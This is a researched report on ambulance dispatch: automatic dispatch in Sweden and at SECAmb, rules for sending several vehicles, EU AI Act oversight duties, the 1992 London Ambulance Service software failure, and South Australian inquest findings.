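That result would be useful only if staff acted on it, and a Danish trial suggests that they might not. In *Impact of caller’s degree-of-worry on triage response in out-of-hours telephone consultations*, a computer randomly showed or hid the caller's worry rating in 11,413 calls. Seeing the rating made no clear difference to how many patients staff referred for a face-to-face consultation. Staff didn't use the rating systematically and were reluctant to rely on it.

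An ambulance service that wanted dispatchers to consider callers' worry would have to tell them how much weight to give it. The highest worry rating multiplied the odds of a hospital admission by about 2.4 compared with the average caller. If it raised the odds that the first ambulance crew will need help by the same factor, it would be just enough to justify a second ambulance in the quiet area of the earlier example, where the evidence had to multiply the odds by 2.1. The dispatcher would need much stronger evidence in the busy area, where the required factor was 8.5.

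## Automatic dispatch and the rules for changing it

A dispatcher needs time to use information that the software lacks. In the most urgent cases, Sweden's national emergency operator now lets its software send the ambulance without waiting for a dispatcher. SECAmb also uses automatic dispatch for its most urgent calls, and its written procedure covers how dispatchers should review the result and when they should send more than one vehicle.

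### SOS Alarm's two-second dispatch

SOS Alarm, a publicly owned company, answers all of Sweden's 112 calls. It also dispatches ambulances in 17 of the country's 21 regions, according to *Quantifying discrepancies between EMS time intervals in the Swedish Registry*. The company has been building its automatic dispatch system since 2019. Fredman and Byrsell, in *From manual routines to life-saving automation*, report that the system now handles most cases at the highest priority level, 1A. It alerts an ambulance as soon as the call-taker has set the priority.

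Sahlgrenska Universitetssjukhuset (2024), a hospital in Gothenburg, gives cardiac arrest, a blocked airway, penetrating injuries and drowning as examples of 1A. Stroke, childbirth and suspected sepsis belong to the next level, 1B, where Fredman and Byrsell recommend automation if local conditions allow. SOS Alarm rated 62,568 cases as 1A in 2025, just under 5% of its medical cases (Danielsson and Petersson, 2026, *Patientsäkerhetsberättelse för SOS Alarm Sverige AB 2025*).

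In manual dispatch, a free dispatcher has to join the call, take in what the caller has said and the call-taker has written, check the region's instructions, look for a vehicle and alert it. Fredman and Byrsell say that this used to take 20 to 30 seconds and that the software takes less than two. Byrsell (2024), in *Larmcentralen*, gives a median of 23 seconds for manual dispatch and 2 seconds for automatic dispatch. The means were 40 and 4 seconds.

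With manual dispatch, the mean wait is much longer than the median, so a minority of patients must have waited far longer than 23 seconds, perhaps because every dispatcher was busy. Automation may help those patients most.

These figures come from Byrsell, who coordinates research at SOS Alarm, and Fredman, who works for its partner company Heartrunner, so both have an interest in the system. Neither source gives the number of cases or the period they cover. The cases that dispatchers handled by hand may also have been harder. For example, if the software leaves a case to a dispatcher whenever no suitable ambulance is free, the manual cases would have taken longer anyway.

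The measurement also starts only after the call-taker has set the priority, and ends before the crew moves. Fredman and Byrsell say that ambulances now arrive sooner after the call, but give no figure. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of automatic ambulance dispatch, although Danielsson and Petersson list it among the subjects SOS Alarm is studying.

Fredman and Byrsell also argue that automation frees dispatchers for more complex work, but the time freed is small. Even if the software handled every 1A case and saved a dispatcher 36 seconds each time, it would save about 626 hours a year, or roughly seven minutes a day at each of SOS Alarm's 14 centres. Those minutes could still matter if they came when several urgent calls arrived together.

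The evidence is somewhat better on automatic alerts to volunteers, who can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Byrsell compares six months of manual alerts with six months of automatic alerts in three Swedish regions. Volunteers arrived before the ambulance in 41.2% of cases with manual alerts and 51.5% with automatic alerts. The number who gave resuscitation rose from 62 to 94, partly because the number of alerts rose from 226 to 305. The comparison had no control group, so other changes between 2023 and 2024 may explain some of the improvement.

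Automatic alerts can also prevent omissions and delays. In the Copenhagen region, dispatchers alerted volunteers in only 57% of eligible cases (Hildebrandt, 2026, *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*). *Advancements in Public First Responder Programs for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes how volunteers in Stockholm and Gothenburg lost their head start because dispatchers alerted them more than a minute after the ambulance. But alerting volunteers doesn't make an ambulance unavailable for other calls, so these results only partly apply to dispatching vehicles.

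### The case for sending first

The argument for sending first is strongest in a cardiac arrest. According to *Shortening Time to Arrival in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Maleczek, Ruthner and colleagues, 2026), the chance of a good neurological outcome falls by 13% for every minute without circulation. At that rate, a 21-second delay removes about 5% of the remaining chance, and a 36-second delay about 8%. If a patient has a 20% chance, help arriving 21 seconds sooner raises it to about 21%. The gain is smaller if a bystander is already giving chest compressions.

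Software that sends an ambulance before a dispatcher reviews the choice will sometimes send a worse one than the dispatcher would have. Suppose each such mistake delays the ambulance by four minutes, and automation saves every patient 21 seconds. If nobody corrects the mistakes, automation shortens the average wait as long as they occur in fewer than about 9% of cases. If dispatchers catch half of them early enough to cut the delay to one minute, the limit rises to 14%. Reviewing assignments after the ambulance has been alerted therefore makes automation worthwhile with less accurate software.

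The most urgent cases also suit automation because the choice of ambulance is usually simple. In the models described earlier, the best policy nearly always sent a high-risk patient the nearest suitable ambulance. For someone with a sprained ankle, the 21 seconds matter much less, and the best choice of ambulance depends more on coverage.

Limiting automation to 1A still includes some calls that some Swedish dispatchers thought needed a person listening. A stabbing, for example, is a penetrating injury, but it may also be an assault still in progress. The ambulance can set off immediately, as long as someone warns the crew before they arrive. SECAmb requires its dispatchers to speak to the crew whenever they receive information about safety at the scene.

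### How SECAmb dispatchers review an assignment

Under SECAmb's procedure of November 2025, dispatchers must review and amend automatic assignments to Category 1 incidents. Patients in this category get the nearest available vehicle of any type, so the dispatcher mainly checks the map to see whether the software has found it.

SECAmb deliberately excludes one group of responders, the duty team leaders who manage crews and incidents in the field, from automatic dispatch. They can still respond to a confirmed cardiac arrest. When one of them is nearest, the service expects the software's assignment to be incomplete, and a dispatcher who sees this has to add that person by hand.

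For less urgent incidents, a dispatcher may hold back the nearest free ambulance if another is about to become available. SECAmb allows this only if the second ambulance will reach the patient within 30 minutes and before any ambulance that is free now. Under this rule, the dispatcher in the earlier Swedish example could wait for a crew due to arrive in 20 minutes instead of sending one with a 30-minute drive. If the two times were 32 and 40 minutes, the dispatcher would have to send the free ambulance, even though waiting should be faster. Some patients wait a few minutes longer because of the limit, but it protects others when a crew takes longer than expected to finish.

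Dispatchers need only give a written reason to hold back a vehicle within this limit, but they must decide on any assignment outside SECAmb's dispatch rules jointly with a dispatch team leader, a clinician or the control-room manager. Managers in the field shouldn't routinely overrule dispatchers. Whenever they overrule one, they must give a clear reason, and any disagreement goes immediately to a more senior manager.

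### When more than one vehicle goes

SECAmb tells dispatchers to keep the number of responses per incident low where possible. A dispatch team leader reviews every incident with two or more vehicles. The procedure also sets out which incidents should get more than one vehicle from the start.

| Incident | What SECAmb sends at first |
|---|---|
| Category 1, nearest vehicle is not an ambulance | The nearest vehicle and an ambulance |
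| Cardiac arrest | At least four people, including a paramedic, and at least one ambulance |
| Imminent birth, or baby already born | Two ambulances, and a response car if it is nearest |
| Category 1 seizure | A paramedic, in a second vehicle if the first has none |
| Other Category 1, ambulance nearest | One ambulance |
| Category 2 | One ambulance; a car as well may be worth considering if the ambulance will take over 18 minutes |
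| Category 3 | One ambulance, or a car if no ambulance is available |

A birth needs two ambulances because there will soon be two patients. A cardiac arrest needs four people rather than a set number of vehicles, and trained volunteers count towards the four. Volunteers don't count towards SECAmb's target for responses per incident, so a dispatcher can send a nearby volunteer as extra help without worsening performance against that target. Staff on the critical care desk may listen to the call and decide that one vehicle is enough, but they have to record why.

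The neighbouring South Central service has a longer list of incidents that call for automatic backup, but the list applies only when the first responder is alone in a car or lacks the right skills. It appears in *Multiple Operational Resource On Scene Procedure* (Cook, 2018) and includes stroke, unconsciousness, chest pain that may come from the heart, and a pedestrian hit at 20 miles per hour or more. For other incidents, the control room waits for the responder to request an ambulance. South Central was due to review this procedure in November 2023, so newer rules may have replaced it.

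If the dispatcher sends one vehicle and its crew later needs another, the crew may have to wait. At SECAmb, the most serious requests, such as those for a patient in or close to cardiac arrest, get an immediate response. Dispatchers handle requests one grade lower in order of the time the crew asked. In SECAmb's example, a request made at 11:00 gets a vehicle before a Category 2 patient who has been waiting since 10:50, unless there is a clinical concern. The crew can still wait a long time if no vehicle is free, and after 30 minutes the dispatcher must ask how the patient is and escalate the request.

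This affects the earlier threshold for sending a second ambulance. In the busy area with few vehicles nearby, sending one at once was worthwhile if the patient had at least a 54% chance of needing it, assuming it would arrive 8 minutes sooner than if the crew had to ask for it. If the wait for a free vehicle increases that difference to 25 minutes, the threshold falls to 27%. During a shortage, sending an unnecessary second ambulance does more harm, but relying on getting one later is also riskier.

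Automatic dispatch can also produce duplicates, and SECAmb's conditions for cancelling a duplicate are hard to meet if the callers are strangers who don't know the patient's name or age. The dispatch team leader then investigates, and can ring the caller back, listen to the recording, check earlier incidents or contact the police. Dispatchers must also check that the crew is responding to the higher-priority report.

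### One incident from dispatch to release

Suppose a woman rings SECAmb because her husband has collapsed and isn't breathing. The software assigns the nearest vehicle, a paramedic's response car 4 minutes away. The dispatcher checks the map and finds nothing closer. Because the car can't take the patient to hospital, the dispatcher also sends an ambulance that is 9 minutes away.

That makes three people, and a cardiac arrest requires four. A duty team leader is 6 minutes away, so the dispatcher adds them by hand. Two minutes later, a neighbour reports a collapsed man at the same address but doesn't know his name. The software opens a second incident and assigns another ambulance. The dispatcher suspects the second incident is a duplicate but can't cancel it alone, so a dispatch team leader rings the neighbour, confirms it is the same man and recalls the extra ambulance at 2:05.

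The paramedic arrives at about the same time and finds that the man has fainted and is breathing normally. The control room then recalls the duty team leader. The first ambulance continues because the paramedic wants the man to go to hospital, and it arrives at 2:11.

The car is now the surplus vehicle, even though it was the right one to send first. SECAmb wants response cars to leave as quickly as possible, and routinely stands them down 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, which here would be 2:26, unless the responder reports a need to stay. South Central's rule is that they leave as soon as it is clinically safe. If the paramedic needs four minutes to hand over the patient, the car is free at 2:15.

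Cook also sets times for the control room to step in. If the control room has heard nothing 10 minutes after the second vehicle arrives, it contacts the crews. After 20 minutes, a crew that won't be taking the patient to hospital must explain why it is still there and estimate when it will be free. At very busy times, the control room can ask a crew to leave for another emergency if the patient's condition allows.

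Simple practical problems can keep a surplus vehicle at the scene. South Central found that the second vehicle to arrive sometimes blocked in the first, so crews should park where the first can get out. The second crew should bring whatever equipment the first has asked for, so that the first can restock and leave. If the paramedic has to travel in the ambulance, the car may be left without a driver. If the journey is longer than 15 minutes, the control room should consider having a manager take the paramedic back to the car, which leaves the ambulance free for another patient.

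Releasing an unneeded second crew promptly from the scene lowers the threshold for sending a second vehicle, as an early stand-down does. For a crew that takes 10 minutes to arrive, with three incidents an hour and the earlier assumptions, the threshold is 35% if the unneeded crew stays for 15 minutes and 26% if it leaves after 3 minutes.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or decide which calls those services should answer first. Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and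 authority.

Whether these duties cover a dispatch system depends partly on how it works. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a program that always sends the nearest free ambulance might not count, even if it acts without human approval. The definition is much more likely to cover software that has learned from past calls to recognise a cardiac arrest, even if it only displays an alert.

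These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A service should check the current text in the EU's Official Journal for the date now in force. The Act doesn't bind English ambulance services such as SECAmb.

*Applied Artificial Intelligence Solutions for Accessible European Emergency Services* (Bokor, Stănilă and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI in Europe's 112 systems as patchy and mostly experimental. It proposes a design that keeps dispatchers involved and lets people trace and challenge the AI's part in setting priorities. Tracing a decision helps an investigator afterwards, but a dispatcher can use the explanation during the incident only if it takes seconds to read.

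### Overriding a vehicle that has already left

A recall button would probably let dispatchers reverse an assignment, but reversing it helps less the longer the ambulance has been driving. If the software has sent an ambulance with a 9-minute drive and the dispatcher knows of another with a 6-minute drive, switching helps the patient only during the first 3 minutes. After that, the first ambulance will arrive sooner. If the two drives differ by only a minute, a dispatcher who takes 40 seconds to notice can save the patient just 20 seconds.

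A dispatcher who opens the incident straight away can often still change the assignment before the crew has driven in the wrong direction. SECAmb gives crews 60 seconds to start moving before the dispatcher follows up, so an ambulance that the software alerts after two seconds may not leave for most of a minute. In Sweden, dispatchers typically needed only 23 seconds to make the whole assignment by hand.

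The greater danger is that nobody reviews an automatic assignment in time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 automatic assignments are wrong, and that dispatchers recognise 60% of the wrong ones they review. With the same legal power to override, they would correct 12 of the 50 if they reviewed 40% of all assignments in time, and 27 if they reviewed 90%.

The software could flag the assignments most likely to need changing, since busy dispatchers may not be able to review every assignment faster. It could flag an assignment when the ambulance's recorded position is several minutes old, another vehicle is almost as close, or the call-taker has added something important since the dispatch. It would miss problems that nobody has entered, so dispatchers would still need to be able to override an assignment without a prompt.

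A service can measure how much oversight it has by recording when a dispatcher first opens each automatically assigned incident and when the vehicle starts to move. SOS Alarm already has supervisors check staff as they work. In 2025, Danielsson and Petersson counted 10,457 such checks on medical 112 calls and 567 on ambulance dispatching. The dispatching checks could include whether anyone reviewed the automatic assignments in time to change them.

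## The London dispatch failure of 1992

On Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched its whole control room to new dispatch software and removed most of the ways staff had used to correct it. By the following afternoon, staff were choosing ambulances themselves again. South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which was responsible for the service, commissioned an inquiry. The *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) traces how small errors in the software's data led to long waits across the city.

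### What the service wanted to automate

Under the old system, call-takers wrote each emergency on a paper form. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who looked for duplicates and passed it to the allocator for one of three areas of London. The allocator chose an ambulance from handwritten notes on each vehicle, and someone else telephoned the station or radioed the crew. The national standard allowed three minutes for all this.

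The service wanted call-takers to do nearly all of the dispatching. Once the call-taker had entered the details, the software would propose an ambulance. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the incident, the call-taker could accept the proposal and alert the crew. In simple cases, this could happen within a minute of the call. Allocators would handle only the remaining incidents. No other British emergency service had tried to automate so much.

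Call-takers still had to accept each proposal, so dispatch wasn't quite automatic. But without paper records to check a proposal against, they had little basis for rejecting it. The 11-minute rule also relied on the software's own data. If the software placed an ambulance 5 minutes away when it was really 20, the proposal met the rule and no allocator looked at it.

The system's data about vehicles came from equipment that reported each vehicle's position, and from crews, who pressed buttons on a terminal to report each stage of a job. Both sources often failed. The radio system had black spots, and its channels were overloaded when crews logged on at the start of a shift. Busy crews forgot to press the buttons or pressed them in the wrong order. Until October 1992, an error in a formula hid every 53rd vehicle. The inquiry team believed that most bad proposals came from wrong or missing vehicle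 data, although the software that chose between vehicles also had errors.

Overrides could add to the problem. Stations were used to choosing which ambulance to send. When they sent a different one from the one assigned, the software produced an exception message that somebody had to resolve by hand. Until then, the software's record could show the wrong ambulance as busy. Overriding a proposal safely therefore meant correcting the record as well as sending a better ambulance.

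### The same software with fewer corrections

For months before the switch, staff had used parts of the system with paper printouts as a backup. In each area, an allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. They could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override a proposal that looked wrong.

On 26 October, managers changed how the control room worked without changing the software. They rearranged the room, removed the paper records, separated the allocators from the radio operators and combined the three areas into one. They also told staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed, and to speak to crews as little as possible.

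When the new arrangements began at 7 a.m., there were few incidents and staff could cope with the errors. As incidents increased, more vehicles were recorded with the wrong position or status, and the allocators were less able to spot and correct these errors.

A hypothetical case shows how the errors spread. An ambulance sets off, but the software doesn't register the crew's button presses, so it puts the incident back on the list of those needing attention. The patient's wife rings to ask where the ambulance is, and a call-taker who doesn't recognise the repeat call opens a second incident. The list now has two entries for a patient who already has an ambulance on the way. If somebody sends another ambulance, the next patient has to wait for one from further away, and that patient's family is more likely to ring back too.

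Exception messages also multiplied, because unresolved ones generated more. The growing list slowed the software, and older messages scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff could easily miss them. At one stage, incidents appeared so fast that allocators lost time trying to keep them on screen.

Suppose, for illustration, that each message staff don't resolve in time leads to two more. If they resolve 80% in time, 100 original errors produce about 167 messages in total. If they resolve 60%, the total is 500. At 50% or less, the list keeps growing for as long as these conditions last. A control room that becomes only slightly slower at correcting errors can therefore go from coping to being overwhelmed, even if the software is no worse than before.

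Checking a proposal also became slower and kept ambulances out of use. Once an allocator had selected an ambulance, nobody else could assign it while the allocator tried to contact its crew. The software took longer to find a vehicle when the free ones were further away.

Two attempts to relieve the pressure created other problems. Somebody cleared the list of exception messages to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. Limiting radio conversations helped more electronic messages reach crews, but it also meant that staff and crews didn't talk to each other to correct wrong or multiple assignments.

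The London failure shows that the need to override can be greatest when dispatchers have the least capacity to do it. One case can't show how often this happens. It is also unclear how much of the failure came from restricting overrides, because managers changed so many things at once. The service returned to its earlier way of working on 27 October with reasonable success, but it also added call-takers, so the recovery doesn't show how much the restrictions mattered.

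### More calls without more emergencies

The first official explanation was that London had been unusually busy. On 28 October 1992, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament there had been "a dramatic increase in calls" (Hansard, 1992). In February 1993, she told Parliament that this was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993).

The inquiry team found that ambulances had carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than on an average day that October. Total calls were high but within the range expected on 95% of days. Most of the increase came from people ringing back about a late ambulance and from duplicate reports that nobody had identified. After the team adjusted for the unusual number of repeat calls, the total was only 6% above the October average.

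Because there were too few call-takers to handle the extra calls, the average wait for an answer peaked at around 10 minutes on 26 October. Callers then had to wait for an ambulance, and the share of incidents that an ambulance reached within 15 minutes was far below the month's average.

A dispatcher who judges incident volume by the number of calls or the length of the list could therefore mistake a failure like this one for a surge in emergencies. A surge requires more ambulances, but when the extra calls are repeats, someone needs to match them to the incidents already on the list.

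The inquiry report lists multiple vehicles sent to one incident among the direct effects of wrong vehicle data but gives no number, so it is impossible to say how much of the shortage came from duplicate dispatches. Before the inquiry finished, Tech Monitor relayed a report that the software called for another ambulance, and then another, when the first did not acknowledge. The inquiry's account is less dramatic but compatible with this, since incidents that already had an ambulance went back on the list if the crew's status reports were incomplete.

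Investigating suspected duplicates before cancelling them, as SECAmb does, takes time that London's staff didn't have.

### Software that groups repeat reports

The inquiry team suggested that software could compare the time and location of incidents and point out possible duplicates for the allocator to judge. *Designing a Human-in-the-Loop AI System* (Dursunoğlu, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish prototype that also uses what callers say. The software transcribes emergency calls, groups reports by location and meaning, estimates how severe each incident is and shows the results on a map, but a person still makes the decisions.

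They have tested the prototype on synthetic calls, including simulated surges. They report promising results for classifying calls, and say its confidence estimates matched how often it was right. They are still working on comparisons with other methods, tests with users and trials under field conditions, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents duplicate dispatches or saves operators time.

Overall accuracy wouldn't be enough to judge a tool that groups duplicate reports for ambulance work, because merging two patients' reports by mistake is worse than missing a duplicate. A useful trial would count the two errors separately and measure whether busy operators notice the wrong groupings. In the London failure, a tool that found most duplicates could have slowed the growth of the list, but if operators had to check every suggestion carefully, it might have given them another list to watch.

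### The later crash and the claims about deaths

Many retellings merge two different failures. On 26 and 27 October, the software was sometimes very slow, but it did not fail technically and largely did what its designers had intended. The system crashed shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when staff were already choosing ambulances themselves. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system alerted a vehicle. When the memory ran out, the system locked up, and the backup didn't take over. The University of St Andrews teaching case *The London Ambulance Computer-Aided Despatch System* says the system "failed completely" shortly after its introduction, which fits the November crash but not the October failure.

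The crash did less damage than the failure in October 1992, when the software kept making proposals and staff had to work out which were wrong. After the crash, staff listened to the recordings to make sure they had every call, then went back to paper. The crash happened at a quiet hour, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a blank or frozen screen also makes it obvious that people have to take over. When a later London system crashed, the service again used paper and radio and said it knew of no resulting delays, according to Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009).

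The same Digital Health article says the 1992 failure caused delays of up to 11 hours and "reportedly claimed up to 30 lives". Publicity at the time put the death toll at 20. The inquiry report supports neither figure. It says coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991, almost a year before the failure, and had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them.

That doesn't prove the delays caused no deaths. A coroner may be unable to tell whether a patient would have lived if help had come sooner, and the inquiry reported only four months after the failure. The claims about deaths are unproven, and there is no good evidence for any particular number.

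Long waits in London also predated the full use of the software. Ambulances were supposed to reach 95% of emergencies within 14 minutes, but a written answer in Hansard (1992) shows that the share fell from 85% in 1987–88 to 64% in 1991–92. After the failure, MPs raised one death that had happened in July, when an ambulance set out promptly but couldn't find the address. Even a death after a long wait that October might not have been due to the software.

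### A nearer crew reassigned in South Australia

Coroners have since examined deaths that followed a change made by a dispatcher. *Inquest into the death of Scott Cayirylys* (Ryan, 2020) covers a New South Wales case in which a dispatcher downgraded the response code and no ambulance was allocated until police reached the scene. A South Australian inquest established almost minute by minute how a dispatcher came to change a plan.

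*Inquest into the Death of John Douglas Kennedy* (Kereru, 2025) examined the death of a 65-year-old man whose wife rang for an ambulance at 12:19 a.m. on 16 April 2020. He had chest pain and difficulty speaking between breaths. The software gave the call Priority 2, with a target of 16 minutes, but a person, not the software, chose the ambulance.

The nearest crew was six minutes away at a hospital, finishing with another patient. The dispatcher radioed them at 12:21, and they said they would be "a few minutes". The dispatcher told them the job was theirs if they became available, but didn't enter the assignment in the computer. Another crew was about 14 minutes away and had no patient.

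Waiting for the nearer crew would get help to the man sooner only if that crew could leave within about eight minutes. The dispatcher expected them to need three or four, so waiting was reasonable at first. But the dispatcher didn't ask for a definite time or follow up, and about seven minutes passed without any contact.

At 12:29, a paramedic from the nearer crew rang and proposed taking a patient from the hospital to Adelaide instead. The dispatcher agreed and sent the more distant crew to the man with chest pain. That crew arrived at 12:43. The man's heart stopped at about 12:44, and he received the first defibrillator shock about 10 minutes later. He died in hospital.

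The paramedic knew about the hospital patient's transfer, which nobody had yet entered into the software. That patient was seriously ill but already had a doctor, nurses and a defibrillator nearby. The dispatcher and the paramedic didn't discuss how sick the man at home was. When staff entered the transfer a few minutes later, the software gave it Priority 3, below the man's call. The new information about one patient didn't justify changing the assignment without comparing both patients.

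Kereru found that the nearer crew could have arrived by about 12:41, and that the other crew could have arrived by 12:40 if the dispatcher had sent it at the start. Either crew might have prevented the death, but without an autopsy she couldn't be more definite. She recommended that the service discourage paramedics from asking for particular cases, and remind dispatchers to send the most appropriate crew regardless of paramedics' preferences.
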